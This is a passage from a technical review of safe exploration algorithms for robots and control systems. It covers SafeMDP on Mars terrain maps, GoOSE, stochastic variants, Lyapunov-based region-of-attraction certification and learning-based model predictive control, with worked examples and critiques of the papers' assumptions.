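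$$R^{\text{ret}}(S, \hat S) = \hat S \cup \{s \in S : T(s,a) \in \hat S \ \text{ for some } a\}$$

A way back may take several moves, so the algorithm repeats the return step, each time adding the states in S that lead to those already found. When no more states join, the result R̄^ret contains every state with a certified route back. The system may then visit

$$\hat S_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1}) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat S_{t-1})$$

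In the valley example, the moves are dangerous rather than the cells. SafeMDP therefore treats each move as an extra state between two cells, with its own safety value.

Each round has four steps:

1. Update the GP's intervals and compute Ŝ_t.
2. Among the expanders in Ŝ_t, choose the one with the widest interval.
3. Travel there by the shortest certified route.
4. Measure the safety feature and add the reading to the GP.

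The run ends when no expanders are left or their widest interval is at most ε. Always measuring the expander with the widest interval gets a lot of information from each measurement, but it can send a rover back and forth across the map.

The system must also be able to get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed. A seed with only one state meets this condition if the system can stay there.

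If the seed is valid, L and B are correct and β follows the proven formula, then with probability at least 1 − δ every state along the way is safe, and after at most t* measurements

$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat S_t \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0)$$

These are the reachable regions from the SafeOpt theorem, except that each step of their construction now also requires that the rover can reach the added states and return from them. The formula for t*, which counts measurements, has the same form as SafeOpt's. A rover may make many moves between measurements.

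### The Mars terrain test

The 2016 paper tested SafeMDP in simulation on real elevation data from Mars. The map covered 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre cells. The simulated rover, modelled on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the team set the limit at 25° to be cautious. The rover started on a fairly flat area between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave.

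The GP modelled the terrain's height, with a length scale of 14.5 m, a prior standard deviation of 10 m and a noise level of 0.075 m. Before any measurements, these settings imply an expected height difference of about 0.9 m between neighbouring cells. The limit is 0.47 m, so the rover needs measurements nearby before it can certify a climb.

In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. The team also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed:

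- Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move.

The test clearly shows why the algorithm needs both requirements, but it is weaker evidence for the guarantee. The team certified moves with the GP's intervals and used L only to find expanders. They fixed β_t at 2, a multiplier of only about 1.4 in the paper's notation, and aimed for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the GP's settings to make exploration on this grid safe and productive.

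### Exploring for a reward

SafeMDP maps the safe region and ignores what the rover came to do. Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, added an unknown reward, such as the scientific value of a place. Their algorithm sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones, then solves two planning problems. The optimistic one treats all uncertain states as safe, and the pessimistic one treats them all as unsafe. The rover moves to the certified state with the highest value of

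$$\eta\,J^{\text{opt}} + (1-\eta)\,J^{\text{pess}}$$

where the two J values are the total future rewards in the two problems, and the user chooses η between 0 and 1.

Suppose going left is worth 10 in both problems, while going right is worth 8 if the uncertain states are unsafe and 14 if they are safe. Going right scores 11 with η = 0.5, so the rover goes right, but only 9.2 with η = 0.2, so it goes left. The rover therefore explores uncertain states only where the possible gain is large enough.

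On 100 random maps, this method collected 77% of the reward available to a planner given full information in advance, compared with 70% for SafeMDP. That difference is modest given how much the results varied between maps. The gap with SafeMDP was much larger on a Mars map with a small region of interest, where the new method collected a total reward of 36, Moldovan and Abbeel's method 29, and SafeMDP 5. On a larger map of the area around Holden Crater, the new method scored 67 and SafeMDP 0, but a planner with full information scored 458. The new method can also get stuck in a poor region, because it isn't guaranteed to expand the safe set far enough to find the best reward.

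### When exploration of safety may stop

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) obtained such a guarantee by splitting the run into two stages, as StageOpt does. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region and then searches for reward inside it. The second stage no longer has to account for uncertainty about safety, because the region is fixed.

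With high probability, the resulting behaviour is nearly optimal except during a limited number of time steps. Moves between states count towards this limit, so its formula includes the map's diameter, which is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect.

Wachi and Sui propose a test called ES² for stopping exploration early, because SNO-MDP, like StageOpt, would otherwise map the whole reachable region. The test sets up an imaginary planning problem that favours leaving the certified region. It assigns certified states the lower bound of their reward and states that might be safe the upper bound, and it lets the planner enter these uncertain states freely. If the best plan still stays inside the certified region, further expansion can't lead to a better one, and the second stage begins.

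Suppose each future reward counts for 90% of the one before, so that a reward of 1 per step is worth 10 in total. If the certified region yields at least 0.7 per step, staying there is worth at least 7. An uncertain state next to it might yield as much as 1 per step, for a total of 10, so exploration continues even if that state is very unlikely to be safe.

A second version, P-ES², accounts for this probability and usually stops sooner, but it does not guarantee near-optimal reward. Its formula applies the risk again at every step, as if the state's safety could change while the rover remains there. If the uncertain state in the example has a 90% chance of being safe, the formula gives it a value of only 4.7, and exploration stops. Counting the risk once would give 9, which is more than staying is worth. Stopping too early can reduce the reward, but it does not affect safety in either version.

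Wachi and Sui measured each method's reward on a Mars map of 40 by 30 cells, as a share of what a planner with full knowledge could collect. No method took an unsafe action.

| Method | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| 2018 method | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Without early stopping, the two-stage method did worse than the 2018 method, so the improvement came from the stopping test.

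### Finding a safe path to a goal

A rover that already has a destination needs to explore even less. GoOSE suits this task because it certifies only what its current goal requires. Turchetta and colleagues compared it with SafeMDP on 800 random maps with sides of 20 to 90 cells, and GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements to find a first safe path.

They also ran 64 scenarios on 16 Mars maps whose sides were 100 to 150 cells long. The table gives each result as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

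| Method | Measurements before the first path | Cost of the exploration route | Computing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| 2018 method by Wachi and colleagues | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

The 2018 method had by far the lowest travel cost because it minimizes that quantity directly, but it may never find a path even if a safe one exists. If there is a path within the region GoOSE can safely learn about, GoOSE eventually finds the shortest one.

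GoOSE also expands the safe set faster after each measurement. If the data are good enough to certify a chain of 20 states, SafeMDP still adds only one per round, because it allows only states one move away from the previous set. GoOSE repeats the safety and return checks until the set stops changing, so it can add the whole chain at once.

For the Mars scenarios, the team first fitted the GP's settings to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on each map. They suggest that satellite images could provide such data. Many other machines have no such source of data about places they haven't visited.

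### When a move can go wrong

All of these algorithms assume that the user knows exactly where each action leads, so they only have to learn which states are safe. They can look for a way back with an ordinary route search on a map, and a route that passes the check stays valid when the rover drives it.

A rover that skids breaks this assumption. If each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways, the rover has a 12% chance of completing a 20-move route without a slip. Each slip may put it on ground that the algorithm never checked.

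Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend GoOSE to random moves with known probabilities. (The algorithm in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) also allows the probabilities to be unknown.) They start from the set I of states that pass the safety test and the current safe set S, and look for states from which the robot can return. One step of this search is

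$$r(S, I) = S \cup \{s \in I : \mathbb{P}[T(s,a) \in S] > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{P}[T(s,a) \in I] = 1 \ \text{ for some } a\}$$

The algorithm includes a state only if some action there might bring the robot back and cannot take it out of I. It repeats this step to include states with longer routes back. By chance, a move could still leave the robot in a part of I with no way back, so the algorithm replaces I with the set it has just found and starts again, until no more states are removed. From any remaining state, the robot returns with probability 1, although it may take many attempts.

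Similarly, the robot may try to reach a new state only if it could return from every possible outcome of the move. In the valley example, this rules out any move along the rim that could end in the valley, even if the chance of slipping is one in a million.

In a simulated test, a robot crossed a square map with dangerous areas. Each move had only a 35% chance of going in the intended direction, and otherwise went diagonally to one side or the other. Safe Stochastic Explorer reached the goal safely in all 80 runs, on eight maps. GoOSE, which the team had adapted to check each intended state before moving, broke the safety limit in 65% of its runs.

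### What the continuous version gives up

The return rule doesn't work when positions are continuous and the noise is Gaussian. Such noise gives the robot some chance of landing in any region, so the rule would forbid every move as long as any unsafe region exists. Shinde and colleagues therefore drop the return rule in their continuous version, which means the robot can get stuck.

The continuous version still checks safety at the state where the robot will end up. It combines the GP's uncertainty with uncertainty about that state, approximates the distribution of the resulting safety value with a bell curve, and checks a bound on that value against the limit. To cover the path between two states, the paper also suggests tightening the limit by L × d_max/2, where d_max is the longest possible step.

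The paper describes other practical shortcuts. The user can keep β fixed and certify states with the GP's intervals instead of the slope limit. The algorithm can also multiply β by 0.99 whenever it finds no new target, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that value, a state that just passes the test has about a 7% chance of being unsafe, even under the GP's own posterior. Shrinking β removes the guarantee, whether the algorithm or an operator does it.

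| Method (425 simulated runs each) | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Adapted GoOSE, shrinking β | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, shrinking β | 88.5% | 9.9% |

With β fixed, Safe Stochastic Explorer neither reached the goal nor broke the limit in about 23% of runs. Shrinking β reduced that share to under 2% but raised the violation rate by about three percentage points. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to unsuitable GP settings. Accounting for random moves clearly helps, but a violation rate of 7% is far too high for a machine that can't survive a single violation.

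### Pushing unknown objects

Shinde and colleagues also apply the method to a robot arm that must push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. The robot can't predict exactly how a container will respond to a push, so the algorithm treats the response as random. It fits a separate GP to each container, using the arm's position relative to that container, so earlier measurements remain useful after the container moves. A position counts as safe only if it is safe for every container. This version has no return guarantee either, because a container that moves can block the way back.

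The team simulated 55 runs with 11 arrangements of containers weighing between 0.25 and 5 kg, and allowed a tilt of up to 18°. The algorithm needs an assumed variance for the random part of each move. With a variance of 0.000175, the arm reached its goal in 82% of runs and exceeded the tilt limit in two. With 0.0002, it reached its goal in 76% and never exceeded the limit. A version that ignored randomness exceeded the limit in 51% of runs. At 95% confidence, 55 runs without a violation rule out only true violation rates above about 5%, so they don't show that the larger variance is safe enough.

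The team tested the method on a real robot arm with two arrangements of Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam. The arm reached its goal in both without tipping a can too far, whereas an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over. The method doesn't account for collisions between objects, so it could fail to detect the danger of pushing one can into another.

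## Certifying and enlarging a region of attraction with a Lyapunov function

A rover can wait on a safe cell while its software looks for a route back, but a robot balancing a pole can't, because the pole starts to fall as soon as the motors stop. The robot is safe only in states from which its controller can bring the pole upright again. A Lyapunov function lets an engineer prove that the controller can do this from a whole set of states while looking only one step ahead.

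### Why a decrease in one step is enough

Let x be the state, such as the pole's angle and speed, with x = 0 as the resting point. A policy π chooses the action π(x), and the system moves to f(x, π(x)). The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to rest without leaving the set.

A Lyapunov function v is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Its level set for a number c contains every state with a value of at most c:

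$$V(c) = \{x : v(x) \le c\}$$

Suppose that v falls in one step from every state in this set except the resting point:

$$v\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < v(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in V(c),\ x \ne 0$$

Then V(c) lies inside the region of attraction. A system that starts in V(c) stays there, because each step takes it to a state with a lower value. If f, π and v are continuous and V(c) is bounded, the system's value also approaches zero. Each step from a state with a value between, say, 0.1 and c lowers v by at least some fixed amount, so the value falls below 0.1 after a finite number of steps. The same argument works for any smaller positive number.

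The decrease has to hold throughout a level set. If v falls only on some other set of states, the system could step to a state outside that set where v is lower but may rise again. This cannot happen with a level set, because it contains every state with a lower value.

### The 2016 method for a fixed controller

In their 2016 work on regions of attraction, Berkenkamp and colleagues kept the controller fixed and used a GP for the unknown part g of the dynamics. They worked in continuous time, where the condition applies to the rate at which v changes:

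$$\dot v(x) = \nabla v(x)^\top \big(f_{\text{known}}(x) + g(x)\big) < 0$$

Here ∇v is the slope of v in each direction. The rate depends linearly on g, so the GP for g also gives a prediction and a standard deviation for the rate. Where v is steep, the same uncertainty about the dynamics makes the rate more uncertain.

Each round has three steps:

1. Find the largest c for which the upper bound on the rate is below a small negative margin at every grid point in V(c). The margin covers the states between grid points.
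2. Drive the system to the certified state where the GP is most uncertain.
3. Measure how fast the state changes there, and update the GP.

The first step is to find a single number, which is easy once the bounds are available. The method assumes that v is known and already decreases near the resting point, and that the model's resting point is also a resting point of the real system. If a robot's true balance point differs slightly from the modelled one, we cannot prove that the robot settles at the modelled point, although we may be able to prove that it stays nearby.

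The team simulated a pendulum 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg. The model given to the algorithm was linear and frictionless, and its mass was 0.05 kg too low. A torque limit prevented the pendulum from recovering from angles beyond 30°. The seed set covered angles up to 5° at low speed. The region computed from the wrong model alone included states from which the pendulum would have fallen. After 100 measurements, the algorithm's region was still conservative, partly because of the margin used to account for states between grid points.

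### How the 2017 algorithm also changes the policy

A fixed controller limits how large the region of attraction can become. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues let the learner improve the policy as well. Their algorithm works in discrete time, so it needs measurements of the state but not of its rate of change.

For each state x and action a, the GP predicts the next state μ(x, a). Its uncertainty σ(x, a) is the sum of the standard deviations of the state variables. Since v is usually not linear, the algorithm uses a slope limit L_v to bound the next value of v:

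$$u_n(x,a) = v\big(\mu_{n-1}(x,a)\big) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,a)$$

In the version with the full proof, the algorithm intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, as SafeOpt does, so the upper bounds never increase.

A computer can check only finitely many states. The algorithm therefore applies a stricter test at each grid point in the level set:

$$u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v$$

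The number τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_f and L_π are the slope limits of the dynamics and the policy. Moving from a grid point to a state up to τ away changes the current value of v by at most L_v τ, the action by at most L_π τ, and the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ. Together, these changes can't use up a margin of L_Δv τ. The published theorem checks only grid points inside the level set, but a state near the edge may have its nearest grid point just outside, so it is safer to test those points too.

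In theory, the policy update would select the policy with the largest certified level set, but that problem is intractable in general and ignores performance. The practical version uses gradient descent to reduce the expected long-term cost, with a penalty that rises with the upper bound on v. It then computes the largest level set c_n that passes the test under the new policy. If the region has shrunk, the user can return to the previous policy.

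The remaining step is to choose an experiment. The permitted ones are

$$S_n = \{(x,a) : x \in V(c_n),\ u_n(x,a) \le c_n\}$$

An experimental action may raise v, as long as the next state stays in the certified level set. From there, the current policy serves as a backup that brings the system back. Among the permitted pairs, the algorithm chooses the one with the widest interval for the next value of v.

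### A worked example

Suppose a system has one state variable and v(x) = |x|. This is a simplification, since v should be smooth and |x| has a kink at zero. The GP predicts that the next state under the policy is 0.5x, with an interval of ±0.3x². The interval is narrow near the resting point, where the model is accurate.

Let L_v = 1, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.6, which gives L_Δv = 2.6. With grid points 0.02 apart, no state is more than τ = 0.01 from a grid point, so the margin is 0.026. A grid point passes if

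$$0.5|x| + 0.3x^2 < |x| - 0.026$$

| State | Upper bound on next value | Must be below | Passes | Upper bound after interval halves | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | −0.006 | No | 0.010 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.074 | Yes | 0.052 | Yes |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.974 | Yes | 0.650 | Yes |
| 1.60 | 1.568 | 1.574 | Yes | 1.184 | Yes |
| 1.80 | 1.872 | 1.774 | No | 1.386 | Yes |

The test passes for |x| from about 0.054 to 1.61. If new measurements halve the interval everywhere, the outer limit rises to about 3.28. A finer grid would raise the outer limit much less, because even with no margin, the original interval would limit it to 1.67.

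Suppose the certified region reaches 1.61 and the system is at 0.5. The policy's action leads to a value of at most 0.325. Another action with an upper bound of 1.5 would still be a permitted experiment because 1.5 is below 1.61, although it might triple the system's distance from rest.

Near zero, the test fails however good the model is, because v can't fall below zero. From a state with v(x) = 0.02, for example, v can't decrease by the required 0.026 in one step. Halving the grid spacing shrinks the uncertified zone from 0.054 to about 0.026, but no finite grid removes it.

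The seed set covers this gap. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the initial policy already returns the system to rest from every state in a small zone, and they exempt that zone from the stricter test. In the example, the zone has to extend to about 0.054. The exemption applies to the initial policy's actions, so a new policy must either keep those actions near the resting point or come with a separate proof of stability there. Otherwise, the test would still show that the system reaches the zone, and in this example the system would also stay there, but it would not be proven to come to rest.

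### What the 2017 theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that three properties hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every certified level set lies in the true region of attraction under the current policy. Every permitted experiment leads to a state in that region. After enough measurements, the permitted experiments include every state-action pair in R̄_ε(S₀), the counterpart of SafeOpt's reachable region for the given v.

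| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The next state depends only on the current state and action | A gust of wind can push the system out of the region |
| Sensors measure the full state with sub-Gaussian noise | Intervals can be narrow around wrong values |
| The slope limits of the dynamics, the policy and v are correct | v may rise between grid points |
| The unknown part of the dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most B | Intervals can miss the real next state |
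| The initial policy works throughout the seed set | Even the first experiment may be unsafe |
| The user supplies a suitable v | The certified region may be tiny |
| The learner can find the best policy and reach every certified state | Part of the region stays unexplored, but safety is unaffected |

The safety results hold for any well-calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence intervals contain the true function everywhere with the stated probability. The GP and its norm bound are one way to get such a model, but the proof of full exploration relies on them specifically.

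With q state variables, the number of measurements n* needed for full exploration is the smallest integer for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \ge \frac{C\,q\,L_v^2\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The published theorem has L_v² in the denominator, but the proof has it in the numerator. The numerator makes sense because a steeper v turns the same uncertainty about the next state into a wider interval for v. As with SafeOpt, the count is very pessimistic.

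The last row of the table also leaves out a practical problem. The theorem assumes the learner can measure any permitted pair, but a real pendulum can reach a particular angle and speed only by moving through other states. The backup policy keeps the pendulum safe on the way but doesn't ensure that it gets there.

### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the 2017 algorithm only in simulation, again on an upright pendulum with a torque limit. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy applied too little torque and worked only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

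After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy also brought the pendulum upright much more effectively, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

In the experiment, the team fixed β at 2 instead of using the proven confidence intervals, because the theoretical values of β were too cautious for efficient learning. They acknowledge that this gives a high-probability decrease in the Lyapunov function for each state separately. A region of attraction needs the decrease to hold at all its states together, so the theorem doesn't cover the region they obtained.

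The practical algorithm also loses the guarantee of full exploration, because it updates the policy by gradient descent and certifies states directly with the GP's intervals. For efficiency, it tries only actions close to the current policy's. These choices don't make it less safe if the intervals hold. Using the local slope of v instead of its steepest slope anywhere speeds up exploration and keeps the safety guarantee.

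*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists the same difficulties as practical bottlenecks: the need for an initial safe policy, and the caution caused by slope limits, grids and wide intervals.

### Where the Lyapunov function comes from

A mechanical system's energy is the natural candidate for a Lyapunov function, but in continuous time it often narrowly fails the requirement to decrease strictly everywhere away from the equilibrium. A swinging weight with friction, for example, loses no energy at the instant it turns around, so engineers often add a correction term to the energy.

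Another candidate is the value function from reinforcement learning, which is the total future cost of following a policy. If each step costs r(x), which is positive away from rest, then

$$v(x) = r(x) + v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)$$

Without discounting, the value function v is lower at the next state than at the current state x by exactly r(x), the cost of the current step. (The 2017 paper has an inequality pointing the wrong way at this step.) The pendulum experiment used a value function computed from the model's predictions, with later costs discounted. Discounting weakens the argument, because with a discount factor of 0.99, v falls only where r(x) is more than 1% of v(x). The algorithm still tests whether v decreases, so an unsuitable value function shrinks the certified region but doesn't make it unsafe.

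A poor choice can reduce the region to nothing. Consider a system with two state variables that follow

$$x_1 \to 0.5x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad x_2 \to 0.5x_2$$

This system returns to rest from every state, so its region of attraction is the whole plane. With v = x₁² + x₂², the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), and v rises from 1 to 4.25. Every level set contains a scaled copy of this state, so this v cannot be used to certify any of them. With v = x₁² + 10x₂², the value falls from 10 to 6.5 for the same state and also falls from every other nonzero state, so every level set can be certified.

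For a nonlinear system, engineers often derive a quadratic v from a linear approximation of the dynamics. Its level sets are ellipses, while the true region of attraction may have a very different shape. Even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, the certified region can't extend beyond the largest ellipse throughout which v decreases.

### Learning the shape of the level sets

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, trained a neural network to fit the level sets to the region. They defined v(x) as the squared length of the output of a network φ:

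$$v(x) = \varphi(x)^\top \varphi(x)$$

Each layer of the network is built to output zero if and only if its input is zero. However the network is trained, v is therefore zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, so it only remains to check that v decreases.

Training starts from the largest level set of v that passes the grid test. The algorithm samples states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates each one forward. If a trajectory enters the certified set, its starting state must be safe, because the policy returns the system to rest from anywhere in that set. Training then adjusts the network so that the level set of v contains the safe states and excludes the others, with a penalty wherever v fails to decrease at a safe state. The algorithm then repeats the grid test, because the penalty does not guarantee that v decreases.

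On a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, the learned level set covered most of the true region after 18 rounds. It covered more than an ellipse from the linear approximation, and more than a sixth-degree polynomial that a standard method had fitted to the dynamics without the torque limit. Training can get stuck, and the certified region can shrink between rounds, usually because of failures near the resting point, where v is almost flat. Richards and colleagues reduced this problem by giving those states more weight.

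Later work has improved the training and the treatment of this inner zone. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide how far beyond the certified set to sample, which gives larger certified regions than using a fixed factor. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) combines a quadratic function near the resting point with a neural network farther out.

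Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, train v together with a controller for known dynamics. The controller is nearly linear near the equilibrium, so stability there follows from linear theory for any trained network. Farther out, the method still requires checking after training that v decreases. In their two examples, a numerical search found no state where a decrease was impossible, but they note that this is not a formal certificate.

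One can also relax the decrease condition instead of improving v. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) requires a decrease over several steps rather than at every step. In the two-variable example, v = x₁² + x₂² falls over five steps from every state. But it can rise in between, as it did from 1 to 4.25, so the system may leave the level set before it returns, which matters if there is a wall just outside.

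### Learning a certificate together with uncertain dynamics

When the dynamics are uncertain, Richards and colleagues suggest training the network for v on the GP's mean prediction and certifying the result with the GP's intervals. A wrong prediction may produce a badly shaped v, but safety depends only on the intervals and slope limits.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) keeps v quadratic and updates the certified set as the GP learns. The method starts from a known linear model and uses the GP for the rest of the dynamics. At every step, an optimizer picks the action closest to the one a standard linear controller would take, subject to the condition that v falls fast enough even in the worst case within the GP's interval. If no action meets this condition, the optimizer may violate it at a penalty,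 so the guarantee covers only steps without a violation.

In a simulation with two state variables, the certified set grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds, and the system never broke a limit. In the first three rounds, however, the GP's 95% intervals contained the true value at only 37% of the test points. Intervals with such low coverage can't support the guarantee, so the lack of violations in those rounds is not evidence for it. Tonini and colleagues recommend checking the coverage regularly and widening the intervals where necessary.

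Their theorem also has a gap. They define the certified set as all allowed states in which some action makes v fall sufficiently, and conclude that the next state is in this set too, but a lower value of v does not ensure that. The argument works only for a level set that lies entirely inside the certified set.

Neural networks can also represent the unknown dynamics. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Zhou and co-workers learned the dynamics with one network, proved stability for that model, and used slope limits to extend the result to the real system. As in the 2017 grid test, a large enough decrease in the Lyapunov function leaves room for a bounded model error.

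*Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) learns the dynamics and the Lyapunov function v together from recorded trajectories. The learned dynamics are adjusted so that v falls at every state where it is below 1, except the resting point, and does not fall where it is 1 or more. The set of states where v is below 1 is then exactly the learned model's region of attraction.

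The real system's region of attraction can differ from the model's. In three simulated examples with two state variables, 0%, 0.7% and 3.3% of the states that the model placed inside the region were outside the real one. A polynomial method made no such errors, but it needed the exact equations and found much less of the region in the hardest example. The training data came from starting points on both sides of the true boundary, including some from which the system diverged. The method of Harting and colleagues is therefore useful for mapping a region from existing or simulated data, but someone exploring a real machine can't collect such data safely.

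In *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, Shen (2025) fits v directly to recorded trajectories, without a model of the dynamics. The method allows some violations of the decrease condition because real measurements are noisy. A function that decreases along most of a recorded path is useful evidence that a controller works, but it doesn't certify a level set, which also contains states the robot has never visited.

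## Planning safely with a learned model of the dynamics

A Lyapunov function lets the controller look only one step ahead, but the user has to supply a function that fits the system. A planner can work without one by predicting where a series of actions would take the system and accepting the series only if all the predicted states are safe. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller carries out only the first action of the plan, measures the new state and plans again.

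Predictions several steps ahead quickly become uncertain with a learned model. If the current state is known exactly, a GP gives an interval for the next state. The second step starts from somewhere in that interval, so its uncertainty adds to the first step's, and unstable dynamics magnify the total. Nonlinear dynamics also distort the uncertainty, so even if it starts as a bell curve, the result generally has no exact formula. Many planners replace it with another bell curve that has roughly the right mean and variance. This often works, but a safety check based on the replacement ignores the approximation error.

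### Enclosing the next state in an ellipsoid

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, include that error. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, splits the dynamics into a known part f_known and an unknown part g, which a GP learns. It describes the possible states at each step by an ellipsoid. To predict the next step, it replaces f_known with a linear approximation around the ellipsoid's centre p and uses the GP's prediction at p for the whole ellipsoid. For a fixed action a, the error in each state variable is then at most

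$$\beta\,\sigma(p,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\nabla}\, r^2 + L_g\, r$$

where r is the distance from p to the farthest state in the ellipsoid. The first term is the GP's uncertainty at the centre. The second allows for the curvature of f_known, with L_∇ as a limit on how fast its slope changes. The third allows for changes in g across the ellipsoid, with L_g as its Lipschitz constant.

The linear part turns the old ellipsoid into a new one. The error limits form a box, which the algorithm encloses in a second ellipsoid. For q state variables, that ellipsoid's half-axes are √q times the half-widths of the box. The paper prints these lengths in a matrix that should contain their squares. Finally, the algorithm encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third. These enclosures add states that the system can't reach. With two state variables, the ellipse around the box has 57% more area than the box.

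A plan that fixes its actions in advance can't correct deviations, so its ellipsoids grow quickly. SafeMPC therefore plans a controller for each step that adjusts the action in proportion to the state's deviation from the ellipsoid's centre. Suppose f_known is 1.2x + a, the GP's interval is ±0.05 everywhere and L_g is 0.1. With fixed actions, each step multiplies the half-width by 1.3 and adds 0.05. If the controller subtracts 0.7 times the deviation, the factor falls to about 0.62. The known part contributes 0.5 of that. The other 0.12 or so comes from g, which depends on both the state and the action, and the action now varies too.

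| Step | Half-width, fixed actions | Half-width, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.452 | 0.120 |

The corrections use up some of the available motor power, so the planner has to keep a reserve for them.

### Keeping a way back ready

SafeMPC also needs a terminal set, which is a region where a known backup policy keeps the system safe indefinitely. A plan of T steps is acceptable if all its ellipsoids lie within the allowed states, its controllers respect the limits on the action, and its last ellipsoid lies inside the terminal set. The system starts in the terminal set, with the backup policy as its first plan. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

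1. It searches for a new acceptable plan from the current state.
2. If it finds one, it stores this plan in place of the old one.
3. If it finds none, it deletes the first controller of the old plan, which it has already used, and adds the backup policy at the end.
4. It applies the first controller of the stored plan and updates the GP with the result.

Suppose T = 4 and the search succeeds at time 0 but fails at times 1, 2 and 3. The system then carries out the rest of the plan it found at time 0, which brings it into the terminal set at time 4. From there, the backup policy can take over for as long as the search keeps failing.

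Koller and colleagues' safety proof allows the search for a new plan to fail, because it only needs the old plan to remain valid. The search can fail if the ellipsoid for one more step extends beyond the terminal set, even if the real system would stay inside. If the GP's intervals hold, the real state is inside the ellipsoid predicted for the current step under the old plan, so the remaining controllers still lead to the terminal set. New data don't change this, because the theorem relies on the intervals from all rounds holding simultaneously, so the failure probability δ covers the entire operating time.

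The proof assumes that the planner knows the current state exactly and that no random disturbances act on the system. An extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), suggests handling measurement error by starting each plan from an ellipsoid that contains the true state. It also relaxes the condition on the terminal set by allowing the system to leave the set again under the backup policy, as long as the system never breaks a limit.

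### Combining safety with a task

The return plan should be short, because its ellipsoids grow with every step. A plan for the actual task often has to cover more steps. A racing driver, for example, needs only a short braking manoeuvre to stay safe, but must think past the next bend to choose a good speed. SafeMPC can therefore simultaneously compute two plans that share at least their first action. The longer plan can use ordinary approximations, since safety depends only on the return plan.

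A simpler design leaves the learner unchanged and checks each action it proposes. In recovery-based shielding, the shield allows an action only if a backup policy could still recover the system afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead. In February 2026, researchers applied this idea using GP models of the dynamics.

Separating the task from the safety check can leave a system stuck. The 2019 version shows this for a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose a robot at position 0 can move one step left, stay, or move one step right. Position −1 has the highest reward but is unsafe, position 1 has a smaller reward, and position 0 has none. A learner that ignores safety always chooses left. The closest safe action is to stay, so the robot remains at 0 forever, although it could safely collect the reward at 1. A planner that considers the reward and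 the safety limits together would go right.

### The SafeMPC experiments

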